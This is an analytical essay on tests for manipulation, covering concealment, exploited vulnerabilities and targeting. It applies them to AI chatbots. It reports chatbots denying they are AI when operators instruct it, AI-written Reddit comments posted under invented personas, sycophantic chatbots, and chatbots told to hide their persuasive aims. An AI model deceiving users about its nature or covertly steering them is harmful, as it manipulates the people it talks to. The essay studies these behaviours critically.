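# How to tell when influence is manipulative: concealment, exploited weakness, targeting and effect

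## What a test for manipulation must do

Manipulation is influence on a person's decisions that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Most manipulation is ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and looks for other ways to change her mind. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, tell her that her friends will scorn her, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

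Several professions have to say what counts as manipulation. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient has not validly consented to an operation if a doctor manipulated them into it. Legislators who want to ban manipulative selling or software need a rule that a court can apply. AI developers have begun to mention manipulation in the documents they publish with new models (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*), so they need something they can measure.

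### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish related kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can point out that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so working late will earn the staff more commission. This is rational persuasion, because she offers reasons that her staff can examine and reject. If the argument fails, she can offer overtime pay, which the three authors also count as persuasion because she makes the offer openly and the staff can turn it down.

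A manager coerces her staff if she threatens to sack anyone who goes home. The threat leaves them one acceptable option, but it doesn't damage their reasoning. They stay because they understand their position. If she makes the same threat without the authority to sack anybody, she deceives them, because they decide based on a false belief she gave them.

A nudge steers people's choices by deliberately changing how options are presented, without forbidding any option or changing costs much. For example, an employer can nudge new staff to save by enrolling them in a pension plan and letting them tick a box to opt out.

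Manipulation overlaps with other kinds of influence. Both Susser and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, so the manager's empty threat counts as both. There may be no single answer to whether nudges manipulate, because the word covers both nutrition labels, which inform people, and arrangements that work on habits people barely notice. One popular defence of nudges is that somebody has to put something at eye level, so choosing what goes there can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't excuse one who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors. This reply seems right to me, both here and against similar defences generally. It removes a bad argument for nudges but leaves open whether they are manipulative.

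"Persuasion" also has a wide sense and a narrow one. Akbulut and colleagues use it for any influence aimed at changing belief or behaviour, with manipulation as a harmful subset, while Susser and colleagues use it only for rational influence. An AI model found to be "persuasive" in the wide sense may therefore have given people good reasons or influenced them in some other way.

A test for manipulation must identify what distinguishes it from other influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Someone who dresses up for a job interview influences the interviewer while giving him almost no evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day, but it would be odd to say that she manipulates him. Current definitions differ on what the distinguishing feature is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full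 awareness or understanding. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as bypassing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. The first definition depends on what the target knows and the second on what happens to her thinking, so they can conflict when a person knows very well that someone is wearing her down.

The tests that follow were built for psychological manipulation, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes from situational manipulation. Noggle retells the story of a man whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit. The man climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, which then admits him. He manipulates the police psychologically, by changing what they believe. His manipulation of the admitting officer, who had already heard the plan, is situational because it changes the officer's situation. Some situational tactics, such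 as redrawing electoral districts, work without changing anybody's mind.

### Identifying manipulation and condemning it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions about manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when manipulative influences are wrong and why. The subject here is the identification question.

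An act can be manipulative and still be justified. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, uses one of the tactics listed above to get her to reveal its location. Most people would say both that he manipulated her and that he was justified. Many philosophers would add that a non-manipulative method would have been better if one had been available. On that view, manipulation always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it.

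A test for manipulation should identify it without first deciding whether the influence is wrong. If manipulation were defined as wrongful influence other than coercion, we would have to settle whether an advertisement was wrong before we could call it manipulative, so calling it manipulative could not help show that it was wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to definitions of this type for roughly that reason. He thinks moral argument should start from facts about the act that give us grounds to condemn it.

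A definition that looks factual can also contain a moral judgment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage" the target's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues reply that how much is sufficient is a question about values, and that this creates a problem for Sunstein, who allows that one may manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. If the trick was justified, then presumably it engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it needed to, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation. Sunstein could avoid this problem by defining "sufficiently" as whatever an ordinary considered decision requires, regardless of the stakes. He would then have to spell out that standard, which is most of the work of defining manipulation.

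How broadly someone defines manipulation still limits how wrong they can consider it. Anyone who counts every influence besides persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that people may only influence each other by argument. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher who defines manipulation broadly, includes the small non-rational kindnesses that put a nervous person at ease, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Under a broad test, then, calling something manipulative is only weak evidence that it is wrong, and a legislator who adopts such a test will need a further criterion for deciding what to ban.

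AI researchers have adopted the same division. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ask first whether a chatbot's influence is manipulation and only then whether it is wrong. In their experiment, some chatbots pursued a hidden aim that would harm the user, and others pursued one meant to help. A test for identifying manipulation must be able to classify both kinds of chatbot the same way when they use the same method.

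### One definition and its parts

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional and covert influence on people's decisions that works by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Much of the recent debate starts from this definition.

This definition has four parts. The influence is intentional, in that someone means to steer the target and to keep the steering hidden, so an accidental effect of a shop's layout doesn't count. It is covert, in that the target is unaware of it and could not easily detect it if she tried to work out what was affecting her choice, though what exactly has to be hidden has long been disputed. It exploits a vulnerability, which may be a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears, or something particular to her, such as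 a private fear or a debt. And it is targeted, in that the manipulator uses information about a person or group to decide whom to approach, when, and with what message.

The longer article says that, strictly, only hiddenness is necessary for manipulation. It treats exploiting and targeting vulnerabilities as the means by which a manipulator imposes a hidden influence, and says that closer targeting makes a practice more worrying but is not what makes it manipulative. The article also requires intent, however, so "only" is a little loose. Shen and colleagues borrow hiddenness, exploited vulnerability and targeting for their study of chatbots, but they don't require an act to show every feature to count as manipulative.

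These parts all concern how someone attempts the influence, so a test built from them is a conduct test. An act that meets it is a manipulative attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An outcome test, by contrast, measures whether the influence changed the target's beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI models between propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how far people change after talking to it).

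Susser and colleagues hold that "manipulate" works like "deceive" rather than "lie", so nobody has been manipulated until the attempt succeeds. Judging whether someone lied requires examining only what he did, while judging whether he deceived anyone also requires examining what his listeners came to believe. But evidence of how targets were affected is often unavailable. They judge that Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled American voters from Facebook data, used manipulative methods, but grant that the extent of the effect is unknown. They therefore turn to manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Calling a practice manipulative in this sense does not require proof that it manipulated anyone.

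Conduct and outcome are not cleanly separate, because whether something is concealed depends partly on the target. An investigator who applies a conduct test may still have to ask what the target knew or could have found out, but does not have to ask whether she changed her mind.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Arguments over these tests are nearly always about whether a condition is necessary or sufficient. A necessary condition is one that a thing cannot do without, and a sufficient condition is enough by itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, if being an elephant guarantees having a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

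One clear case of open manipulation would refute the claim that concealment is necessary for manipulation, and one case of hidden influence that manipulates nobody would refute the claim that concealment is sufficient. A definition that joins features with "and" makes each feature necessary and the whole set sufficient, while one that joins them with "or" makes each sufficient and none necessary. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed an "or" definition in 1978, in which manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

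A condition can also accompany manipulation without explaining what makes an influence manipulative. Suppose every seminar that Lambert attends is good. Lambert's contributions might make them good, or Lambert might be skilled at choosing good seminars and say nothing in them. Similarly, concealment might be what makes an influence manipulative, or it might only accompany manipulation because manipulators do better when nobody notices them. An evaluator can use concealment as a warning sign in either case, but a philosopher who wants a definition needs to know which is true.

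Some philosophers think the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation is hopeless. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature on the usual list is necessary or sufficient. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster with no sharp boundary, in which acts resemble the clear cases more or less closely. If they are right, a counterexample shows only that a feature isn't required, and the feature may still count as evidence. Sunstein, more practically, thinks the law can use an approximate definition if it picks out the forms worth regulating. That seems reasonable for a statute, but its drafters still need to know which cases the definition will misclassify.

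### Five cases

The following invented cases meet some parts of the definition but not others. Three of them closely resemble real ones.

The first is an open guilt trip. A man plans to spend the holidays with friends. His mother tells him that after everything she gave up for him, she will be sitting at the table alone. She is open about wanting him home, he sees exactly what she is doing, and he cancels his plans.

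A cafeteria manager moves the fruit and salads to eye level and the cakes to a low shelf, because customers tend to take what they see first. Every dish stays on sale at its old price. The manager posts no explanation of the arrangement, and people eat more salad.

Suppose a social media platform infers from a fourteen-year-old's posts that she feels insecure about her looks, and at that moment shows her an advertisement for a beauty product. The advertisement contains nothing false, but she doesn't know why it appeared when it did. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on an internal Facebook document about reaching teenagers at such moments, and the company replied that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". In a letter to Meta, Facebook's parent company, the US senator Charles Grassley (2025) wrote that this statement appeared to be misleading. The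 letter cites a whistleblower's allegations and internal messages in which a privacy officer agreed that the company could not confirm that it did no such targeting. The facts of the Facebook case remain in dispute.

A cinema flashes the words "buy popcorn" during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, to sell more popcorn. Nobody buys anything they would not have bought anyway. Real attempts have had similar results. Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, recounts that the advertising man James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales by almost 58% this way, but admitted in 1962 that he had made the study up. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a television programme, and no one called, though almost half of the roughly 500 viewers who wrote in to guess the message said the show had made them hungry or thirsty.

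The last case has no manipulator in the usual sense. An app's software tries different notifications and keeps the ones that bring people back. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the real technique, in which a system learns what to send from feedback such as clicks, dismissals, visits and users switching notifications off. In this invented case, the software ends up sending late-evening messages hinting that a friend is waiting for a reply. Its designers set it only to increase visits and never foresaw these messages. Users now open the app many times a night, and some have tried to stop.

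## Concealment: what has to be hidden, and from whom

Many people think of manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, calls the philosophical version of this view the covertness thesis. If the thesis is right, courts and evaluators could find manipulation by looking for concealment. An obvious problem for it is the open guilt trip, in which a mother gets her son to cancel his plans without hiding anything from him. How serious this problem is depends on what a manipulator has to hide, and defenders of the thesis disagree about that.

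### Four things a manipulator can hide

A cinema that flashes "buy popcorn" without the audience noticing the words hides the stimulus itself. Concealment this complete is rare. When a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, customers can see where the fruit is but miss how its position influences them. The political theorist Alan Ware described this second kind of concealment in 1981, when he wrote that the target does not know, or does not understand, how the other person affects her choices.

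Alan Strudler proposed a stricter condition in 2005. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that someone manipulates a person if they change the person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Suppose the cafeteria put up a sign explaining that people tend to take what they see first, and customers went on taking the fruit. The arrangement of the food met Ware's condition before the sign went up, but it never met Strudler's, because its effect didn't depend on the customers' ignorance. Experimenters can check Strudler's condition by telling people about an influence and seeing whether it still works.

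An influencer can also hide only the aim. Othello knows that Iago is advising him but mistakes him for a friend. Radim Belohrad (2019) argued that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, gives the example of a lobbying organisation that prints marketing material to look like utility bills, so that people see the material but misjudge its purpose.

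Finally, a person may not know that anyone is influencing her. In their longer article, Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis and plans an evening of drinking, though she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and decides not to drink, unaware that her friends planned this.

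Most real cases mix openness and concealment. The fourteen-year-old knows that somebody is using the beauty advertisement to sell her something, but she doesn't know that the platform picked the moment because she felt insecure. With the notification app, it is hard to say who, if anyone, is hiding something, because the users don't know why the late-evening messages appear, but the designers didn't foresee them either.

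Nobody understands everything that affects their choices, so a defender of the thesis has to say how much ignorance makes an influence hidden. Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can spell this out. If a government orders graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, he asks, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer no, because people rely on rough assumptions that are usually reliable. A smoker who sees a frightening picture can guess that health officials put it there to inform and scare him. If the alcohol lobby had in fact bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would switch to drinking, his assumption would be false and the influence would count as hidden.

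This is a good answer for cigarette packets, but it makes the test depend on what people take for granted at a given time. Someone who assumes that advertisers track her online will see through an advertisement that would mislead her grandfather, who thinks everyone sees the same ones. An evaluator applying the test would need evidence about what ordinary users assume, and that evidence would go out of date.

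### Why a known influence might not manipulate

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation has to be hidden because they think it consists in a person's losing authorship of her decisions. Everyone decides under outside influence, but to be the author of a decision, a person must treat her own reasons as the ones that settle it. If she knows that someone is trying to get her to do something, she can weigh that fact with her other reasons, discount what she hears or put up defences. If she doesn't know, she can do none of this, and she may act on somebody else's reasons while taking them for her own.

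They apply the argument to a second set of friends, who want her to drink with them and openly parade the finest martinis in front of her. If she can't resist, they say, her friends have coerced her with an irresistible incentive. If she can resist and drinks anyway, she has been persuaded by bad reasons. Either way the choice is hers, just as it would be if she had noticed a perfect martini on the next table. They treat open guilt trips the same way.

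Even Klenk, who rejects the covertness thesis, grants that it solves a real difficulty. A manipulated person seems to act willingly, yet someone else is partly in control. If she does act willingly, it is hard to say what has gone wrong, and if she doesn't, she looks like a victim of coercion. If manipulation is covert, as the thesis holds, she can act willingly without knowing what is moving her.

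But the argument assumes that anyone who knows about an influence can weigh it, which is a psychological claim that experiments can test. It also assumes that an open influence that succeeds must be either coercion or persuasion by bad reasons. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, disputes the claim about coercion, which Belohrad also relies on. People usually excuse coerced acts, yet no divorce court would excuse an adulterer because somebody had openly seduced him. Drug companies send attractive sales representatives to doctors, who know exactly why, and Cohen infers from the companies' continued spending that the visits work. It would be absurd to say that the representatives coerce the doctors. Knowing about an influence also tends to give a person more control over it, so if open seduction were coercion, hidden seduction would have to be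 coercion as well, and little would be left to call manipulation.

The appeal to bad reasons is harder to dismiss. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother asks how her daughter can do this to her after all she went through, though the matter is trivial and none of the mother's business. The daughter sees through the appeal and reluctantly admits that it works on her anyway. It is odd to say that a bad reason persuaded her, since she never accepted it as a reason. Susser and colleagues could reply that she is weighing the prospect of feeling guilty all week, and that giving in is less unpleasant. That is probably true of many guilt trips, but it leaves out something most people would complain about, which is that her mother knew how to make her feel guilty and did so on purpose.

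### Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, even though all three are rather hard to overlook. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting one. When adolescents press a friend to smoke, he knows what they want.

Klenk adds further cases, some borrowed. In one, a man competes for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide why. After a stressful event she relapses, and he gets the job. In another, a woman named Zaire works in online marketing and understands targeting. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She recognises the sales effort and tries to ignore it, but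 begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk takes a case from the Second World War from Krstić and Saville. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The Black soldiers knew that the promise was false, and the propagandists knew this. They were counting on white soldiers to be unsure whether the Black soldiers believed it, and the resulting distrust led the army to withdraw the Black units. Klenk may be right that nobody was deceived. But the scheme depended on white soldiers not knowing what Black soldiers believed, so unlike the relapse and the guilt trip, it doesn't show manipulation with everything in the open.

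Intuitions about such cases differ, so Klenk also argues from what the thesis implies. Suppose a car salesman works on a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in that car, and she realises what he is doing. If manipulation has to be hidden, he has not manipulated her. Klenk objects that whether the salesman's act is manipulative then depends on the buyer's reaction, and even on her luck. He also thinks the thesis implies that a buyer who could have spotted the trick shares the blame for falling for it. And he fears that governments will choose to educate the public rather than restrain sellers, because that is politically easier.

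The first of these objections is much weaker once we distinguish trying to manipulate from succeeding. Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman tried to manipulate and failed. The objection about blame is also weak, because someone who misses a forged signature is not at fault just because they could have spotted it. Klenk's worry about policy is more serious. It depends on whether awareness protects people, and the evidence suggests that for some kinds of influence it doesn't.

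In their shorter article, Susser and colleagues reply to the open cases by suggesting that an open guilt trip is usually a failed covert one, in which the manipulator tried to work on someone's guilt unnoticed and the target noticed. Such a person is manipulative because she tried to hide what she was doing. This may well describe some parents, but not the nagging teenager, who isn't trying to hide anything. It also implies, strangely, that the mother whose son cancels his holiday failed to manipulate him, even though she got what she wanted by the means she chose.

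Klenk points out another problem with basing the thesis on attempts to hide influence. Much of the worry about online manipulation arises because so much online influence is hidden from users. If only the attempt to hide counts, users' ignorance no longer shows that anyone is manipulating them, and a critic needs evidence that somebody meant to keep them ignorant. Investigators may not be worse off, though, because internal documents sometimes reveal what a company tried to hide, while it is very hard to establish what millions of users understood.

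Whitfield answers that a manipulator need only use methods that leave his intentions obscure and deniable. This suits political speech, where everybody may half know what is going on. *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* (Fus-Holmedal, 2025) finds the same deniability in several devices, including dogwhistles, phrases that carry a message to some listeners and sound innocent to the rest. But a politician who uses a dogwhistle wants some of his listeners to understand him perfectly, and the deniability protects him from everyone else. So Whitfield's answer keeps a kind of concealment, but from a different audience, and it gives up the idea that the target loses authorship because of her own ignorance. It also doesn't cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when the people using them can plausibly deny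 their intentions.

Belohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator. He asks instead whether the manipulator could be fully explicit about her intentions and still succeed. A mother who told her son that she was about to make him feel guilty so that he would come home would presumably fail. Cohen replies that announcing a guilt trip is different from carrying one out, and that someone who sees through a guilt trip can still feel guilty.

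He adds that an influence can still work when it is made explicit. His example is the open-label placebo, a pill that doctors prescribe while telling the patient it is a placebo. Growing evidence suggests that such pills work. This is good evidence that an announced influence can succeed without giving people reasons, but it is a poor example of announced manipulation, because the patient knows what the doctor is doing and wants the same result. Cafeteria customers who had read the sign about the shelves and approved of it would be in a similar position.

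### Hidden influence that manipulates nobody

Defenders of the thesis mostly present concealment as necessary for manipulation. But the longer article by Susser and colleagues also defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making, and a definition has to give a sufficient condition too. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation without the patient noticing what she does to him, which nobody would call manipulation. A definition that requires intentional hiding and an effect on decisions excludes this case, because the nurse isn't trying to hide anything and she affects the patient's body rather than his decisions.

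People who do hide something on purpose are harder to exclude. Cohen notes that a customer doesn't manipulate a vendor merely by keeping quiet about why she wants a product. Similarly, a donor might pay the fees of a student who is about to drop out, and make sure she never learns who he is or why he paid. He changes her decision, but he does so by making it affordable for her to stay, which is a good reason to stay.

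The friends who post articles about calories are more like the donor than Susser and colleagues allow. Susser and colleagues call the posts manipulation, even though they lead the woman to a decision she herself thinks better. She might feel played if she found out, but if the articles were accurate, learning who posted them would give her no reason to start drinking again. Cohen also describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. The company tells no lies, but buyers who learned why the pills were blue would have good reason to change their minds. This suggests that concealment matters most when it keeps people from correcting a mistake. Klenk's own theory also goes beyond concealment, since it holds that a manipulator doesn't care whether his method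 reveals the target's reasons to her.

### Subliminal messages and the law against them

If concealment gave an influence its power, a completely hidden stimulus should work especially well. James Vicary's fabricated popcorn study made this idea famous. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2023) reports that in 1957 he claimed to have flashed messages at 45,699 cinema-goers for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds, and to have sold more popcorn and 18.1% more Coca-Cola as a result.

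Genuine research on subliminal messages has produced mixed results. Zhong and colleagues report that the early studies had flawed designs and poor measures of whether people were unaware of the messages. In a later experiment, a computer program that taught people the tricks of a magic box flashed the correct answer for about 33 milliseconds between two masking slides. These learners did better than groups shown no answer or wrong answers. They presumably wanted the answer already, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a flash can make people want something new. A related technique, priming, exposes people to words or images that bring an idea to mind. In a famous study, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly to the lift, but attempts to replicate the result failed.

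EU law bans subliminal advertising in audiovisual media regardless. As Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, explains, Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques. The ban looks at method alone. A broadcaster that flashed "buy popcorn" during a film would break it even if no viewer bought any. (The EU AI Act also names subliminal techniques, but with further conditions about effect and harm.)

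This simple rule is workable because advertisers have hardly any innocent reason to show people words too briefly to read. The ban therefore prohibits little that is harmless, and regulators can enforce it without settling whether the technique works. A ban on every influence that customers fail to notice would cover shop lighting and background music.

### Labels that reveal an AI

Lawmakers have mostly addressed concealment by AI systems by requiring labels. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In most experiments so far, knowing this has not made people harder to persuade.

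Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. The experimenters chose policies on which few people hold firm views, which should have made an effect of the label easier to find.

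A study of conversations found something similar. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief of their own with a chatbot that argued against it. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Whether the experimenters had introduced the chatbot as an AI or as an "expert" made no significant difference. The disguise was imperfect, since only 45% of the people in the expert group later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

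Health may be an exception. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on beliefs about COVID-19. Confidence fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person, described as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the 13-point figure covers only people who were deceived.

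Labels also seem to matter more for pictures than for written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) describes two experiments in which warning labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible explanation is that people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened, and the label takes that evidence away. Knowing that AI wrote an argument about student athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

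Concealment, as Susser and colleagues define it, requires that the target couldn't easily find out what is hidden. Without a label, the easiest way for a user to find out whether she is talking to an AI is to ask it. *RealityTest* (2026) measured how often models disclose that they are AI. With no other instructions, they did so in 75 to 91% of interactions, but when operators instructed them not to reveal it, the figure dropped to between 3 and 27%. A single sentence of instruction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from close to 90% to under 5%. A user who asks and gets a false answer has done what a careful person would do, and on any version of the covertness thesis, the fact that the chatbot is an AI is hidden from her.

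### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested hidden identity on people who had not agreed to take part. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that change their minds. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments.

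Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). iAfrica reported that, in a draft of the results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the draft also noted that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

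The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The Washington Post (2025) reported that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

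People came to this forum to have their minds changed, so they knew that others were trying to influence them, and they could read every argument. They didn't know who was speaking or that the speaker was running an experiment. This mattered a great deal when the speaker's biography was invented. Readers give weight to what a rape victim says about rape because of what she has been through, so her biography serves as evidence, and here it was false. That makes those comments deceptive whatever their effect. The draft's figures can't show how much the disguise contributed, because they compare undisclosed AI comments with human ones, not with the same comments labelled as AI. Given the labelling experiments, a well-argued comment without a false biography might have been about as persuasive if the account had admitted to being an AI.

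### Revealing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared labelling a chatbot's content as AI-generated with also disclosing the chatbot's instructions. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot was told to argue for a particular position using facts and evidence, and to conceal this goal. A control group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its goal.

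On a 100-point scale, the control group moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, the group with only the AI label moved 13.1, and the group that had seen the instructions moved 6.3. Disclosing the instructions lowered persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The label gave participants little new information, since 98 to 99% of them in every group, including the one without a label, said that they had talked to an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) gives similar evidence that people's beliefs about a chatbot's slant affect how far it can persuade them.

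This result supports Susser and colleagues' account fairly well. People who knew the aim took it into account, argued back more in their heads and moved about half as far. It also shows that part of the effect depended on concealment, as Strudler's condition requires. The chatbot argued with facts, so some of the remaining 6.3 points may be ordinary rational persuasion, which the experiment can't separate from influence that people noticed and failed to resist. The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure reduced the effect, because learning that a speaker has orders to hide its purpose is a good reason to trust it less, even for someone who would not have minded the purpose.

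Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also asked participants how manipulative the conversation had been. Those who had seen the instructions rated it as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. If disclosure removes manipulation, their ratings should have been lower. They may have been judging the attempt, since they had read on the card that the chatbot was meant to conceal its goal. That reading fits the version of the thesis on which trying to hide is what counts, but not the version on which an influence stops being manipulative once the target knows about it.

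Warnings did much less in an experiment on flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Earlier studies had found that such chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict. One group saw no label, and another learned only that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

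Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how much people thought they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends. The lack of a reliable effect is better established for making amends, because the confidence intervals for feeling in the right include an improvement of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

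The two experiments differ in subject and in what they measured, so one can only guess why disclosure helped in one and not in the other. People could see from the policy chatbot's instructions which position to be wary of. Someone warned that a chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" can't tell from the warning whether she is wrong this time. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings didn't change that feeling. If so, a person can know about this influence and still be unable to weigh it as Susser and colleagues expect. Susser and colleagues would have to say that the chatbot either coerced her or persuaded her with bad reasons. But it didn't coerce her, and she may not have noticed any reasons at all, only that she felt better about what she had done.

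Some proposed laws on companion chatbots rely on such warnings. On the evidence so far, a company could display the warning, pass a test based on concealment, and keep influencing its users much as before.

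## Exploiting a weakness: which vulnerabilities count

Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them seems to do little to protect them. This suggests a test based on what an influence exploits, whether or not anyone hides it. Joel Rudinow proposed one in 1978. He first defined a manipulator as someone who tries to influence another person's behaviour through deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness. His final version keeps only deception and weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he included pressure under weakness because he thought pressure is manipulative only when aimed at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

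According to Susser and colleagues, Rudinow thinks a coercer offers an incentive that one could refuse only through "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary". An incentive that people can easily refuse, such as overtime pay, is just an offer. Pressure is manipulative, then, when most people could resist it but the manipulator expects this particular person to give in. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote about medical consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient doubts that the drug is his best option, but she intimidates him and he takes it to stay on good terms with her. On Rudinow's definition, she manipulates him if she is counting on him being easy to intimidate.

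In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill quotes one of Rudinow's own examples, which involves no deception. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game after two weeks without an evening at home. His wife appears in a see-through nightdress and begins to seduce him. He accuses her of doing it only to keep him at home, and she immediately admits it.

Rudinow's full definition also requires the manipulator to expect a change in the target's goals. If Jones's wife had told him, falsely, that his friends had called off the game, he would have stayed in without wanting anything new, so the lie would not count as manipulation. By seducing him, she tries to change what he wants to do that evening. Because she need only suppose that he has the weakness, she has attempted to manipulate him even if he goes off to play poker, which makes Rudinow's definition a conduct test.

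### Weaknesses of everyone, of groups, of persons and of moments

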